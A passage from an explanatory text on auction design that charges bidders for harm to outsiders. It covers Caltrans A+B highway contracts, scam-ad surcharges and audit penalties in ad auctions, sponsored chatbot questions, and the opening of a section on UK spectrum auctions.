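| Faster firm | $10.4 million | 70 | $1.4 million | $11.8 million |

The faster firm wins. The slower firm would have won on price alone, saving the agency $0.4 million but costing drivers another $0.6 million in lost time.

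The daily cost also affects how many days a firm offers. For each day a firm cuts from its bid, it can raise its price by $20,000 and keep the same score. If going from 71 days to 70 costs the faster firm $15,000, and going from 70 to 69 costs $25,000, it will offer 70 days. Bajari and Lewis show that the scoring rule acts like a tax on each day of work, and that the firm chooses the best completion time if the tax equals the drivers' loss.

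This works only if the late penalty is at least as high as the daily cost used in the score. If the penalty were only $12,000, a firm would gain $8,000 for each day it left out of its bid and then took anyway. According to Bajari and Lewis, Caltrans set the penalty too low in some of its first A+B contracts, and contractors bid a single day. In its *Delegation of Authority for Use of A+B Bidding and Incentive/Disincentive (I/D) Provisions* (2000), Caltrans told district offices to keep the daily cost no higher than the late penalty.

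### From a scoring auction to VCG

A+B auctions are scoring auctions, which rank bids by price and something else. They are also pay-as-bid, which means the winner receives the price it asked for. Firms therefore bid above their true costs, just as buyers bid below their true values when the winner pays its own bid.

Changing the payment turns the auction into a VCG mechanism with a cost term. An outcome now specifies which firm does the work and how many days, *d*, it takes. If firm *i* would spend cᵢ(d) on the job, its valuation for that outcome is −cᵢ(d). The outside cost is δd, where δ is the daily delay cost. As long as somebody has to repair the road, the organiser maximises total welfare by choosing the firm and the duration with the lowest value of

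cᵢ(d) + δd

This is the A+B score, with the firm's true cost in place of its price. If S₂ is the best score available without the winner, the payment formula from the pollution case gives a charge of δd − S₂. The charge is negative, so the agency pays the winner S₂ − δd. In the example, the faster firm receives $12.0 million minus $1.4 million, or $10.6 million.

A full VCG mechanism would require every firm to report its cost at every possible duration, but one price and one number of days are enough. The winner's profit is S₂ − [cᵢ(d) + δd], so each firm wants to offer the duration that gives it the lowest score, which is also the one the organiser would pick for it. No bid can change δ, so honest bidding is a best choice for the same reason as before. If $10.4 million is the faster firm's true cost, its profit is $0.2 million, the amount by which its score is below its rival's.

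A firm's choice of days is the same in the pay-as-bid auctions that agencies actually run. Whatever score a firm aims for, it keeps the most money by reaching that score with the duration that minimizes cᵢ(d) + δd. Bajari and Lewis show that the right firm is still guaranteed to win if all firms' costs come from the same distribution. Otherwise, a firm that expects weak competition may add too large a margin and lose to a firm with a worse true score.

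### What happened in California

*Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) studies contracts that Caltrans awarded between 2003 and 2008. It reports that firms completed A+B contracts 30–40% faster than similar standard contracts, and that drivers' gains exceeded the extra amount the agency paid. The working paper version, last revised in December 2011, explains the comparison in detail, though some of its estimates differ from the published ones.

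Most Caltrans districts were supposed to use A+B contracts for projects that cost over $5 million and caused drivers delays valued at more than $5,000 a day, while the San Francisco Bay Area used them for projects lasting more than 100 days. Because the contracts were not assigned at random, Bajari and Lewis's working paper compared 66 A+B contracts with 95 standard contracts that also met these rules, adjusting for the engineer's estimates of cost and time, traffic, lane closures, the type of work, the district and the year. As a check, they also paired each A+B contract with the standard contract most like it.

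On average, the winning firms across all the A+B contracts promised to finish in about 60% of the time the engineer had allowed. By the working paper's estimates for the compared group, drivers gained about $7.0 million per contract, while the winning bid rose by $1.2 million to $2.1 million, depending on the method. Drivers therefore gained at least three times what the agency paid for the extra speed.

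The main doubt about the comparison concerns why some qualifying projects did not become A+B contracts. Often the reason was that a utility company might delay the work, for example by clearing land late. Bajari and Lewis argue that this risk should not affect what a contractor charges for working at normal speed, which is all the comparison depends on. The drivers' gain is a cautious estimate. It assumes that traffic slowed from 55 to 35 miles an hour for no more than five miles, so no driver lost much more than three minutes per trip.

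The increase in the bids overstates the cost to society. The working paper estimates that faster work cost contractors only about $474,000 per contract. The rest of the increase was probably profit and compensation for risk. Extra profit costs taxpayers money, but it does not reduce total welfare.

Bajari and Lewis then used the bids to estimate how a firm's costs rise as it speeds up. A firm can save a few days cheaply by trimming slack from its schedule, but saving many requires longer shifts and larger crews. They estimate that the cost of saving one more day rises roughly with the cube of the days already saved, so a daily charge one-tenth as high still saves nearly half as much time.

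This makes a low charge on every contract surprisingly effective. The table shows the working paper's simulation results for 620 contracts worth $5.24 billion in total. The net gain is the drivers' gain minus the contractors' extra costs.

| Policy | Net gain | Contractors' extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| A+B as Caltrans used it | $359 million | $37 million |
| A+B on every contract, at the full delay cost | $1,518 million | $231 million |
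| A+B on every contract, at 10% of the delay cost | $1,198 million | $27 million |
| No A+B, but strict deadlines 10% shorter | $383 million | $7 million |

A 10% charge achieves almost four-fifths of the gain from the full charge and costs contractors about an eighth as much. Cutting every deadline by a tenth would have done about as well as Caltrans's actual policy of using strong incentives on only 78 contracts.

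In the working paper, the gain from the full charge is 29% of the value of the contracts. In the journal version it is lower, at $1.14 billion, or nearly 22%. The gain depends heavily on the value of drivers' time. In the working paper, if the delay cost is only a third of the estimate, the full charge gains $411 million and the 10% charge $311 million, while the gain from the existing policy falls to $94 million. About a third of the gain from the full charge comes from smaller contracts. Caltrans rarely used A+B for these, so there is little direct evidence of how firms would bid for them.

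### When the work does not go to plan

The model behind these figures assumes that a bidding firm knows how long the job will take. In practice, materials arrive late and machines break down. These surprises change the best completion date, and a contractor will move to the new date only if the contract makes it worthwhile.

Gao, Zhang and Zhao, in *Uncertainty in Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, show why A+B contracts usually fail to do this. Once work is under way, the contractor responds to the bonus for finishing early and the penalty for finishing late, not to the score that won it the contract. In California the bonus is smaller than the penalty. Suppose drivers lose $20,000 a day, the penalty is $20,000 a day and the bonus is $12,000 a day. If the work goes well, the contractor might be able to finish a day early at an extra cost of $15,000. Drivers would gain $20,000,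 but the contractor would lose $3,000, so it finishes on the day it bid. The contractor will make the right choice after every surprise only if the bonus and the penalty both equal the drivers' loss.

Gao and colleagues studied 205 completed A+B contracts from 2003 to 2018. Contractors finished 30% on the day they had bid, 24% early and 46% late. Bajari and Lewis found only one late completion among 40. The difference may partly reflect how the two studies counted delays. Caltrans grants extra days when it changes the plans. Bajari and Lewis recorded these days separately, whereas Gao and colleagues compared the days worked with the days originally bid. If this explains part of the difference, Caltrans's plan changes caused some of the delays that look like bad luck for the contractor.

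Gao and colleagues compare A+B with lane rental, in which the lowest price wins, there is no completion date, and the contractor pays a fixed fee for every day it occupies the lanes. The contractor weighs the fee for another day against the cost of finishing a day sooner, so if the fee equals the drivers' daily loss, the contractor makes the right choice whatever surprises occur. Gao and colleagues estimate the following averages per contract.

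| | A+B | Lane rental |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to drivers | $78.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Construction cost | $17.4 million | $38.1 million |
| Total | $96.0 million | $54.6 million |
| Winning price | $19.0 million | $56.7 million |

The total falls by 43%. The winning price triples, but the contractor returns about $16.5 million of it to the agency in fees equal to the drivers' loss. The agency's net payment is about $40 million, still twice the A+B price.

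The comparison changes the price of delay as well as the design, so these figures do not show that lane rental is a much better design than A+B. The daily cost in the A+B scores averaged about $12,000, while the simulated lane fee averaged about $52,000. Gao and colleagues note that A+B would be just as efficient if its bonus and penalty both equalled the drivers' loss. The estimate also relies on contractors cutting the cost to drivers by almost four-fifths. Nine in ten of the contracts had a daily cost below $21,000, so the data provide little evidence of what such a large reduction would cost.

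Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, give a better idea of how much the form of the contract matters. They used daily site records from 466 ordinary Minnesota contracts with deadlines. In their simulation, a lane fee of only 10% of the delay cost gained $267,000 on an average contract of $1.2 million. The existing deadlines gained $26,000, partly because the state collected penalties on only 24% of late contracts. Strictly enforced deadlines with a late penalty at the same 10% rate still gained far less than the lane fee, because a contractor ahead of schedule has no reason to hurry under a deadline but pays a lane fee from the first day.

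### Why agencies set the daily cost low

An agency estimates the daily cost to drivers by multiplying the number of vehicles by the average delay and the value of an hour of drivers' time. It often puts a much lower figure in the contract. In the working paper's main sample, the average A+B contract had a daily cost of about $15,000, while Bajari and Lewis estimated the drivers' daily loss at about $51,000. They could not fully explain the gap, since Caltrans' stated policy was to charge the estimated cost.

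Caltrans' written rules account for at least part of it. Under the 2000 memo, the daily amount would typically be 50–100% of the calculated cost. Caltrans' *Guidelines for Use of A+B Bidding Provisions* (2002) then capped the part of the charge that represents drivers' delay at 0.1% of the project's estimated cost. On a $15 million project with a calculated delay cost of $18,000 a day, for example, only $15,000 would count. Caltrans' *Policy & Guidelines for use of Cost + Time Bidding Provisions* (2013) changed the cap to 0.3% or $20,000 a day, whichever was lower, and let managers reduce this part of the charge to zero.

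Such a limit can change which firm wins. If the job in the worked example had an estimated cost of $10 million, the 2002 rule would have cut the delay cost from $20,000 a day to $10,000. Ignoring the agency overheads that Caltrans adds to the daily charge, the same bids would have scored $11.0 million for the slower firm and $11.1 million for the faster one. The slower firm would have won, and total welfare would have been $0.2 million lower. A limit based on the project's cost also poorly reflects the harm to drivers, since a cheap repair can block a busy road.

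The agency's budget is the most obvious reason for a low figure. It pays for faster work through higher bids, while the benefit goes to drivers and never appears in its accounts. In the 2000 memo, Caltrans said it wanted to avoid excessive price increases caused by unrealistically short schedules. In 2013 it also mentioned the risk to bidders and the danger that fewer firms would bid. Some Caltrans engineers told Bajari and Lewis they worried that large incentives would make contractors speed up the work itself, when the aim was only to remove slack from the schedule.

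Some of these concerns can justify a charge below the true cost. If the agency has a fixed amount to spend on speed, the California simulations suggest that it should apply a low charge to many contracts. A risk-averse contractor will also want compensation for a charge that makes its income less predictable, but this seems a minor problem at low rates. In the Minnesota simulation, the 10% lane fee gave contractors' payments a standard deviation of only about $12,000, or 1% of the average contract.

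Gupta, Snir and Chen (2015), in *Contractors' and agency decisions and policy implications in A+B bidding*, also conclude that an agency may be right to set the daily cost below the drivers' true loss. In their model, late contractors also pay more for the bonds that guarantee their work and become less likely to win future jobs. They recommend making the bonus, the penalty and the daily cost equal, with no limit on the total bonus. This would remove the gap between bonus and penalty that Gao and colleagues identified, but a contractor would still work too slowly if all three were below the drivers' loss.

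Another possible reason is that faster work can harm other outsiders. After an explosion damaged a ramp near San Francisco, a contractor rebuilt it in 17 days instead of the estimated 50, with crews working around the clock in 12-hour shifts. Such night work may disturb nearby residents, and a score that counts only drivers' time leaves out the residents' lost sleep. Charging the full cost of delay could then push contractors to work faster than is best for everyone affected.

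## Advertising auctions: penalties for harm found afterwards

A website that sells advertising space cannot measure harm in advance the way a highway department can count the traffic on a road before it asks for bids. The harm depends on which ad the website shows, and it may be discovered only after people have acted on the ad.

Each time someone opens a feed or runs a search, the platform automatically auctions the ad space on the screen. Advertisers bid for the user's attention, and the platform keeps the money. The user places no bid, even though a good ad may save them an hour of shopping and a fraudulent one may cost them their savings.

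Users could not simply bid against the ads they dislike, because of what Parker and colleagues call an inspection paradox. Users have to look at an ad to find out whether it deserves their attention, and by then they have already given it. Sometimes they cannot judge the ad even afterwards, as when someone buys a health supplement and never learns whether it did anything. Poorer users would also have less money to bid with.

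### What the platforms say they maximise

Google describes its auction for ad space on Display Network websites in terms close to a VCG objective. According to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*, opportunities go to the advertisers "that value that opportunity most". Google adds that users benefit too, because the auction also considers quality and shows them the most relevant ads.

For search ads, Google calculates a score called Ad Rank, which determines whether and where an ad appears. According to Google's *Ad Rank*, the factors include the bid, the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to, the strength of the competition, and the context of the search, such as the user's location and device. Google also sets a minimum quality for each position on the page. Above that minimum, advertisers often pay less per click for better ads, as Google's *About Ad Rank* explains.

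Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, ranks ads by "total value". The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* lists three ingredients: the bid, the likelihood that the user will engage with the ad, and the ad's quality and relevance. Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives the formula as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + relevance and quality

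An action is whatever the advertiser wants from the user, such as a click or a sign-up.

Real ad auctions are not always VCG mechanisms. Search engines have long used the generalized second-price auction, in which the advertiser in each position pays just enough to keep it. With one position this is Vickrey's auction, but with several, an advertiser can sometimes gain by bidding less than its real value. The examples below have one position unless stated otherwise, so the VCG reasoning applies to them.

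The last part of Meta's formula would be a cost term if it equalled the user's loss in money. Suppose a bank would pay $50 for each new customer and 2% of the people who see its ad would sign up, so each view is worth $1.00 to the bank. A fake investment firm gains $40 from each person who signs up, and 3% do, so each view is worth $1.20 to the firm. Its victims lose $60 each on average, so the harm is $1.80 per view. If the platform deducts $0.10 because the ad looks shoddy, the scam still wins with a score of $1.10. A deduction of more than $0.20 would let the bank win, but the deduction would have to be $1.80 to reflect the harm.

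A quality score can easily fall short of this because it rewards ads that people respond to, and people respond to a convincing scam.

### Charging advertisers for the cost to users

In *Ad Auction Design and User Experience* (2007), Zoë Abrams and Michael Schwarz proposed the more direct remedy of charging search advertisers for the cost their ads impose on users. Yuan Deng and colleagues studied the same problem in 2023 for auctions in which software bids for advertisers.

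With one position, a charge of this kind can follow the VCG rule. Let bᵢ be advertiser *i*'s bid per click, qᵢ the probability that a user clicks, and hᵢ the cost to a user who does. The ad's score is

sᵢ = qᵢ(bᵢ − hᵢ)

The ad with the highest positive score wins. If the best rival score is s₂, the winning advertiser pays hᵢ + s₂/qᵢ for each click. This is the lowest bid that would still have won, so honest bidding remains the advertiser's best choice.

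A misleading but legal ad gets clicks from 4% of its viewers. Each click is worth $30 to the advertiser and wastes $3 of the user's time. The ad's score is $1.08, which beats the bank's $1.00. The advertiser pays $28 per click: $3 for the user's time and $25 for displacing the bank. Under the same rule, the fake investment firm's score is −$0.60, so its ad would not run even if no one else wanted the space.

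A platform has some reason to impose such a charge even if it isn't required to, since users who feel cheated may stop clicking on ads. But the platform bears only part of the harm. A user who loses money to a fake investment firm may never connect the loss with the platform, or may keep using it because their friends do. The charge also requires the platform to estimate the harm before it shows the ad, as a regulator must when it auctions pollution licences.

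### Meta's higher prices for suspected scammers

In November 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had been charging suspected scammers more for their ads. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles, which draw on internal company documents. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

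According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. Below that level, a likely scammer could keep advertising but had to pay more to win an auction. Meta called these surcharges "penalty bids".

In principle, a surcharge like this could serve as a cost term if it equaled the expected harm, which is the probability of fraud multiplied by the loss if the ad is fraudulent. Suppose the platform is unsure whether the investment firm in the earlier example is a scam, and the ad is worth $1.20 per view to the firm either way. Once the probability of fraud passes 11%, the expected harm exceeds $0.20 and the bank's ad is the better choice. Above 67%, the expected harm exceeds $1.20 and the firm's ad should not run at all. The numbers are invented, but they show how far a 95% threshold could be from the best one if the surcharge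 below it is small.

The platform also has a financial reason to choose the wrong surcharge. The table shows what happens in the example if the firm is a scam.

| Surcharge per view | Winner | Platform's revenue | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Scam | $1.00 | $1.80 |
| $0.15 | Scam | $1.15 | $1.80 |
| $0.30 | Bank | $0.90 | None |

A platform that cares only about revenue would set the surcharge just under $0.20, slightly too low to keep the scam out.

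Reuters described the financial effect on Meta as mixed, because it sold fewer scam ads but earned more from each one. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower revenue overall. A fall in revenue suggests that the surcharges drove out some scams, but it does not show that they were close to the amount of harm the scams caused. In one case, Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. It responded by charging the company more, though it says it later cut ties.

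According to the documents, the team that vetted advertisers also had a limit on how much revenue it could give up. In the first half of 2025, the limit was 0.15% of Meta's total revenue, or about $135 million, including any revenue lost by blocking honest advertisers. Stone said the figure came from a projection and was not a hard limit. If it did restrain the team, it had the same fault as Caltrans' caps on the daily delay charge, because it depended on the organiser's finances rather than the harm.

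Meta disputes the 10% figure. Stone called it "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said the documents gave a selective view of the company's work. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. In February 2026, Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, said real scams "might" have brought in 3–4% of the company's 2024 revenue. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads 'might' have accounted for ...* (2026) puts that share at $5 billion to $7 billion.

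### Penalties on the platform

Several plaintiffs have since sued Meta to make it bear more of the cost of scam ads. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America sued in April 2026 and California's Santa Clara County in May. Rhode Island followed in October, becoming the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. The state objects that Meta charged some suspected fraudsters higher prices instead of blocking them, and it is seeking penalties and Meta's profits from the ads. It also alleges that Meta's tools helped advertisers reach the people most likely to respond to fraud, according to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office).

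Meta has argued that Section 230, an American law that shields websites from liability for what others post, protects it from the Consumer Federation's suit. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) quotes the federation's reply that the law does not grant "sweeping immunity".

In Europe, the case depends on whether Meta did enough to assess and reduce the risk from scam ads. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* that these ads had generated billions of views on Facebook and Instagram in the European Union. Meta can reply before a final decision. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

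The effect of such penalties depends on their size. According to a November 2024 Meta document described by Reuters, the company's revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk" was $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Taiwan's government, by contrast, told Meta to verify the identity of all its advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

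In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported a 96% fall in investment scam ads, but the ministry had also started scanning ads with its own AI system and opened a website for reports from the public, so the whole fall cannot be attributed to verification alone.

When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often in other countries. Meta noted in one of its documents that both the revenue and the harm moved with the ads. Taiwan's fine counted only losses to people in Taiwan, so it left out the harm to users elsewhere.

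### Penalties after the ad has run

Parker and colleagues propose a way to penalise the advertiser instead of the platform, without estimating the harm in advance. The platform sells the ad space by VCG, then audits some advertisers to find out how much harm they cause, and fines them accordingly. If it audits one advertiser in ten and makes the fine ten times larger, the expected fine is the same as if it audited everyone.

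In the model, the platform sells *k* identical ad positions, and each advertiser wants at most one. Advertiser *i* knows the value vᵢ of a position to it and the harm hᵢ its ad would do to outsiders. The *k* highest bidders win, and each pays the highest losing bid. The platform can impose the penalty on everyone who bids or only on the winners, and the choice makes a large difference.

A penalty on every bidder works like an entry fee that rises with the harm. It can keep a harmful advertiser out, but an advertiser that enters still bids its full private value, because it faces the same penalty whatever it bids. When there are enough positions for everyone, the effect on entry is sufficient. The auction price is then zero, so if the fee equals the harm, an advertiser enters only when its value is at least as large as the harm.

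Competition makes entry fees less effective. Suppose two bidders compete for one position, and each is equally likely to have a useful ad or a harmful one. A useful ad is worth 10 to the advertiser and harms nobody. A harmful ad is worth 12 to the advertiser but causes 6 in harm, so it adds only 6 to total welfare.

| Rule | Average total welfare |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.0 |
| Entry fee that keeps out harmful ads | 7.5 |
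| Penalty on the winner equal to the harm | 9.0 |

Without a penalty, a harmful ad wins whenever at least one bidder has one, which happens three times in four. The entry fee prevents this but leaves the position empty when both bidders have harmful ads, even though showing one would be better than showing no ad. Under the winner's penalty, a harmful ad wins only when neither bidder has a useful one.

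Parker and colleagues work out when an entry fee should exclude a harmful type that would otherwise outbid the useful one. If a share *q* of the *n* bidders is useful on average, exclusion raises total welfare when the harmful type's contribution, as a fraction of the useful type's, is no more than

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ / (1 − qⁿ)

In the example, this limit is two-thirds, and the harmful ad contributes 6 out of 10. With eight bidders the limit rises to 99.6%, because a useful ad is then almost certain to be available.

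### Why a penalty on winners works

The penalty on winners can achieve the best outcome with any number of bidders. The proof is the same as for the second-price auction, with one extra term.

- Let *p* be the price advertiser *i* would pay if it won, which is the *k*-th highest bid among its rivals, or zero if there are fewer than *k*. Advertiser *i*'s own bid affects neither *p* nor hᵢ.
- If the penalty equals the harm, *i* gets vᵢ − hᵢ − p by winning and nothing by losing. It therefore wants to win when vᵢ − hᵢ is more than *p*, and to lose when it is less.
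- An advertiser wins if it bids more than *p*. By bidding exactly vᵢ − hᵢ, it wins in all the cases where it wants to and in none where it would lose money. If vᵢ − hᵢ is negative, it stays out.
- Every bid is then equal to what the ad would add to total welfare, its value minus its harm. The auction picks the highest bids, so it maximises total welfare.

The last step assumes that the harm from one ad does not depend on which others appear beside it.

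In the licence example, the firms would bid 40, 70 and 50, the same as their scores under a cost term. B would win and pay 50 in the auction and a later penalty of 10, for the same total of 60. The firms would include the harm in their own bids, so the government would no longer need to know in advance how much any of the three plants would harm the residents. It would have to inspect only B's plant.

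The winner's penalty would also deter fraud, provided the platform could collect it. A scammer's gain comes out of its victims' losses, so it cannot exceed them. A scammer that expects to pay for those losses therefore cannot profit from winning the auction and has no reason to bid.

For ads that benefit outsiders, hᵢ is negative and the penalty becomes a reward. The platform would have to fund these rewards, and advertisers would have a reason to exaggerate the good they do. Without rewards, the platform would pass over some ads that deserved to win.

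Entry penalties may be easier to use in some markets, and Parker and colleagues suggest that they could work together with penalties on winners. For advertising, a penalty on winners seems more natural, because an ad that never ran has harmed nobody and an auditor would have to guess what it might have done.

### A simulation with posts from X

To estimate how much these penalties might achieve, Parker and colleagues needed data on the value of ads and the harm they do. They used 11,853 posts from the social network X that had Community Notes, short comments in which users say whether a post is misleading. Other users rate how helpful each note is, and the sample included only posts with a note rated at least 400 times.

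They valued a post at $1 for each like, reply, repost or click it received per month. To estimate the harm, they gave each note one point, plus one for every "helpful" rating and half a point for every "somewhat helpful" one. They added up the points for notes that called the post misleading and subtracted the points for notes that defended it. They then divided the result by the post's age in months and multiplied it by a dollar amount per point.

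The dollar amount per point came from two earlier studies. One estimated that a thousand views of spam ads cost users $1.53, and the other that each interaction with a targeted ad cost them $0.54. These figures came to $2.71 and $2.54 per point, and the baseline simulation used $2.80. A two-month-old post with 20,000 interactions and one critical note that 400 people rated helpful would thus be worth $10,000 a month and do about $561 of harm.

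The simulated auctions drew 8 or 16 posts at random as bidders and sold between one and eight positions. The table shows the average gain in total welfare over ordinary VCG, per winning ad per month.

| Assumed harm per point | Penalty on every bidder | Penalty on winners |
|---|---|---|
| $2.80 | $20 | $52 |
| $10.00 | $430 | $621 |

The higher amount allows for harm to society beyond the platform's own users. Researchers had counted about 89,000 political ads a month on Facebook in 2018. With that many ads, the baseline gains would be roughly $1.8 million and $4.6 million a month.

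These gains are small compared with the value of the posts. The average post was worth $19,764 a month, and $52 is less than 0.3% of that. Average harm at the baseline was only about $560. There was also almost no correlation between a post's engagement and the judgment of it in its notes. Ordinary VCG does most damage when the highest bidders are also the most harmful, which was mostly not the case in these data.

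Scam ads could be very different, and the data provide little evidence about them. Parker and colleagues warn that many of the posts were probably not ads, because X does not let researchers reliably identify promoted posts. Community Notes mainly address misinformation, and the dollar value of a rating is uncertain. Parker and colleagues present the results as an illustration rather than a forecast.

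The $52 is also a best case, because the simulation of penalties on winners chose the posts with the highest value minus harm, as if every audit were free and every expected penalty exactly right. The $20 for penalties on every bidder leaves out the cost of audits too, but it comes from a simpler rule. The researchers searched for the minimum value a bidder should need at each level of harm, and a straight-line rule did about as well as more complicated ones.

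### When an audit penalises the wrong advertiser

Real audits are sometimes wrong, and a mistaken penalty can drive out the advertisers that the platform most wants to keep. Parker and colleagues show this with two advertisers. A small firm with a useful ad values the position at 1, and its ad also benefits outsiders by 1, so it would add 2 to total welfare. A large firm values the position at 2, but its ad causes harm of 3, so it would reduce total welfare by 1.

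The platform audits 10% of winners. When audited, the harmful firm is penalized 50% of the time and the useful firm, wrongly, 40% of the time. If the penalty is *r*, the harmful firm expects to pay 0.05*r* and the useful firm 0.04*r*. Each firm subtracts this amount from its bid and leaves when nothing remains. The useful firm, which would bid 1 without the penalty, leaves once *r* passes 25, since 0.04 × 25 = 1. The harmful firm, which would bid 2, stays until *r* passes 40, since 0.05 × 40 = 2.

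| Penalty | Useful firm's bid | Harmful firm's bid | Winner | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Harmful firm | −1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Harmful firm | −1 |
| 30 | Leaves | 0.5 | Harmful firm | −1 |
| 50 | Leaves | Leaves | Nobody | 0 |

The best result, with total welfare of 2, is for the useful firm to win, but no size of penalty achieves this. At best, the platform can set the penalty so high that nobody advertises.

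The useful firm leaves first because the harmful firm values the position twice as much but is only 1.25 times as likely to be penalised. More frequent audits would not change this order. If the platform audited every winner, the useful firm would leave at a penalty of 2.5 instead of 25, and the harmful firm at 4 instead of 40. For the harmful firm to leave first, the audits would have to be more accurate. If it were still penalised half the time when audited, the useful firm's rate of wrongful penalties would have to fall from 40% to below 25%.

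Even then, the harmful firm would leave only if it expected to pay. A penalty of 40 is twenty times what the position is worth to the firm. A platform could in theory save almost all the cost of auditing by checking very few advertisers and imposing enormous fines, but an honest firm that is short of cash or dislikes risk might stay away, and a fraudster would disappear before the fine arrived. Reuters found that the address of Beijing Tengze's registered headquarters did not exist. Rhode Island claims in its complaint, as quoted by Stanciuc, that a banned advertiser can return "in the time it takes to provide a new email address or phone number".

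Penalties after the event therefore depend on knowing who the advertisers are. Meta said in *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) that it wanted verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. It had estimated in internal documents that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that having to block some of them could lose it up to 4.8% of its revenue. A platform could also ask for a deposit and return it if the ad proved harmless. Some proposals for dealing with false claims online similarly have speakers stake money on what they say. A deposit makes the fine collectable, but small advertisers, like the useful firm in the example, would find it hardest to raise.

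### Ads in chatbots

Chatbots give advertisers a new way to affect users, because an ad can influence the conversation as well as appear beside it. In *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025) study a chatbot that asks a follow-up question before it shows an ad. A VCG mechanism uses the advertisers' reported values to choose both the question and the ad.

In one example, a user asks a chatbot about running shoes. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and the other sells road shoes for beginners. The chatbot can suggest "I am looking for trail running shoes" or "I am an experienced trail runner", and it learns about the user from whether they click. The first suggestion leads to an ad worth $30 to the trail-shoe seller half the time and an ad worth $18 to the road-shoe seller otherwise, an average of $24. The second leads to an ad worth $45 a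 quarter of the time and one worth $12 otherwise, an average of $20.25. The mechanism chooses the first suggestion. Neither seller pays anything, because with that suggestion they never compete for the same user.

Bhawalkar and colleagues leave the user's cost out of this calculation. They define welfare as the sum of the advertisers' expected values and discuss the quality of the user's experience only in a footnote, where they call for "utmost care" and note that company policies and regulations may restrict such designs. They also prove that selling the question and the ad in separate auctions can be arbitrarily less efficient than selling them together, but they again measure efficiency only by the value to advertisers.

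Adding a cost term for each question would make the mechanism account for the user's costs. If the first suggestion cost the user $5 more in time and irritation than the second, this would outweigh its $3.75 advantage to the advertisers, and the mechanism would choose the second. The platform would need a way to measure the irritation, and a user steered towards the wrong shoes may not know it.

Companies have so far relied more on rules than on prices to protect users from this kind of influence. Bhawalkar and colleagues note that most popular search engines have policies against letting advertisers' bids affect suggested searches. Google makes an exception for a product that lets other websites consider revenue when choosing suggested searches, though its policies still require them to put the user's experience first. The AI search company Perplexity has experimented with sponsored follow-up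 questions. Other researchers have proposed letting advertisers bid on individual words of an answer, on a place in a summary, or on how a company trains its model. In a more cautious design, the chatbot writes its answer independently and the ads are inserted afterwards. This stops advertisers from changing the rest of the text, and nobody has to put a price on the harm.

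## Spectrum auctions: limits on interference with other radio users

Telecoms regulators also rely more on rules than on prices. Before selling the right to use certain radio frequencies, a regulator limits the strength of the signals and keeps them some distance from neighbouring frequencies. The auction then picks the winners without taking any remaining interference into account. That interference can cause losses for television viewers and airlines, and regulators in Britain and the United States have made winning bidders pay for some of the repairs.

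### How a mast disturbs its neighbours

A radio band is a range of frequencies, measured in megahertz (MHz). A mobile phone mast transmitting in one band leaks a little power into the next, where it can disturb televisions and other receivers. A receiver cannot separate the leaked signal from the one it needs, since both are on the same frequency, so the mast needs a better filter.

Some interference occurs because no receiver blocks everything outside its band. A powerful signal nearby can overload the receiver even if the mast leaks nothing into that band. A filter on the receiver, a weaker mobile signal or a wider gap between the bands helps.

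The harm varies greatly from place to place. A home beside a mobile mast and far from the television transmitter gets a strong mobile signal and a weak television signal. An amplifier on the aerial can make the interference worse because it boosts both.

A mobile operator bids according to the profit it expects from its own customers. A household that loses a television channel to interference may use another operator, or may keep paying for its phone anyway. The operator therefore has no reason to bid less because of the interference, just as it has no reason to bid less because a sale can raise phone prices. It will take the interference into account only if it expects to pay for repairs or face limits on its masts.

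### The combinatorial clock auction

In 2013, Britain sold licences for 4G mobile services in the 800 MHz and 2,600 MHz bands. The sale raised £2.368 billion from five companies, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Clears UK 800MHz Airwaves for Launch of 4G Mobile Broadband* (2013). It used a combinatorial clock auction, which lets companies bid on packages of licences. Package bidding matters to an operator that can use two neighbouring blocks of frequencies but has little use for one alone.

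1. In the clock rounds, the auctioneer announces a price for each kind of licence, and each bidder names the package it would buy at those prices. The auctioneer raises the price of any kind for which demand exceeds supply, and asks again.
2. Once demand no longer exceeds supply, bidders submit sealed bids in a final round. Each can bid on many packages, but its choices in the clock rounds limit how much it can offer for them.
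3. The auctioneer accepts the combination of bids with the highest total, taking at most one bid from each bidder.
4. The auctioneer works out the VCG price for each winner. If some group of bidders offered more for the licences than the winners would pay, it raises the prices just enough to remove the group's complaint, keeping them as close as possible to the VCG prices.

A short extra stage then settles which exact frequencies each winner receives.

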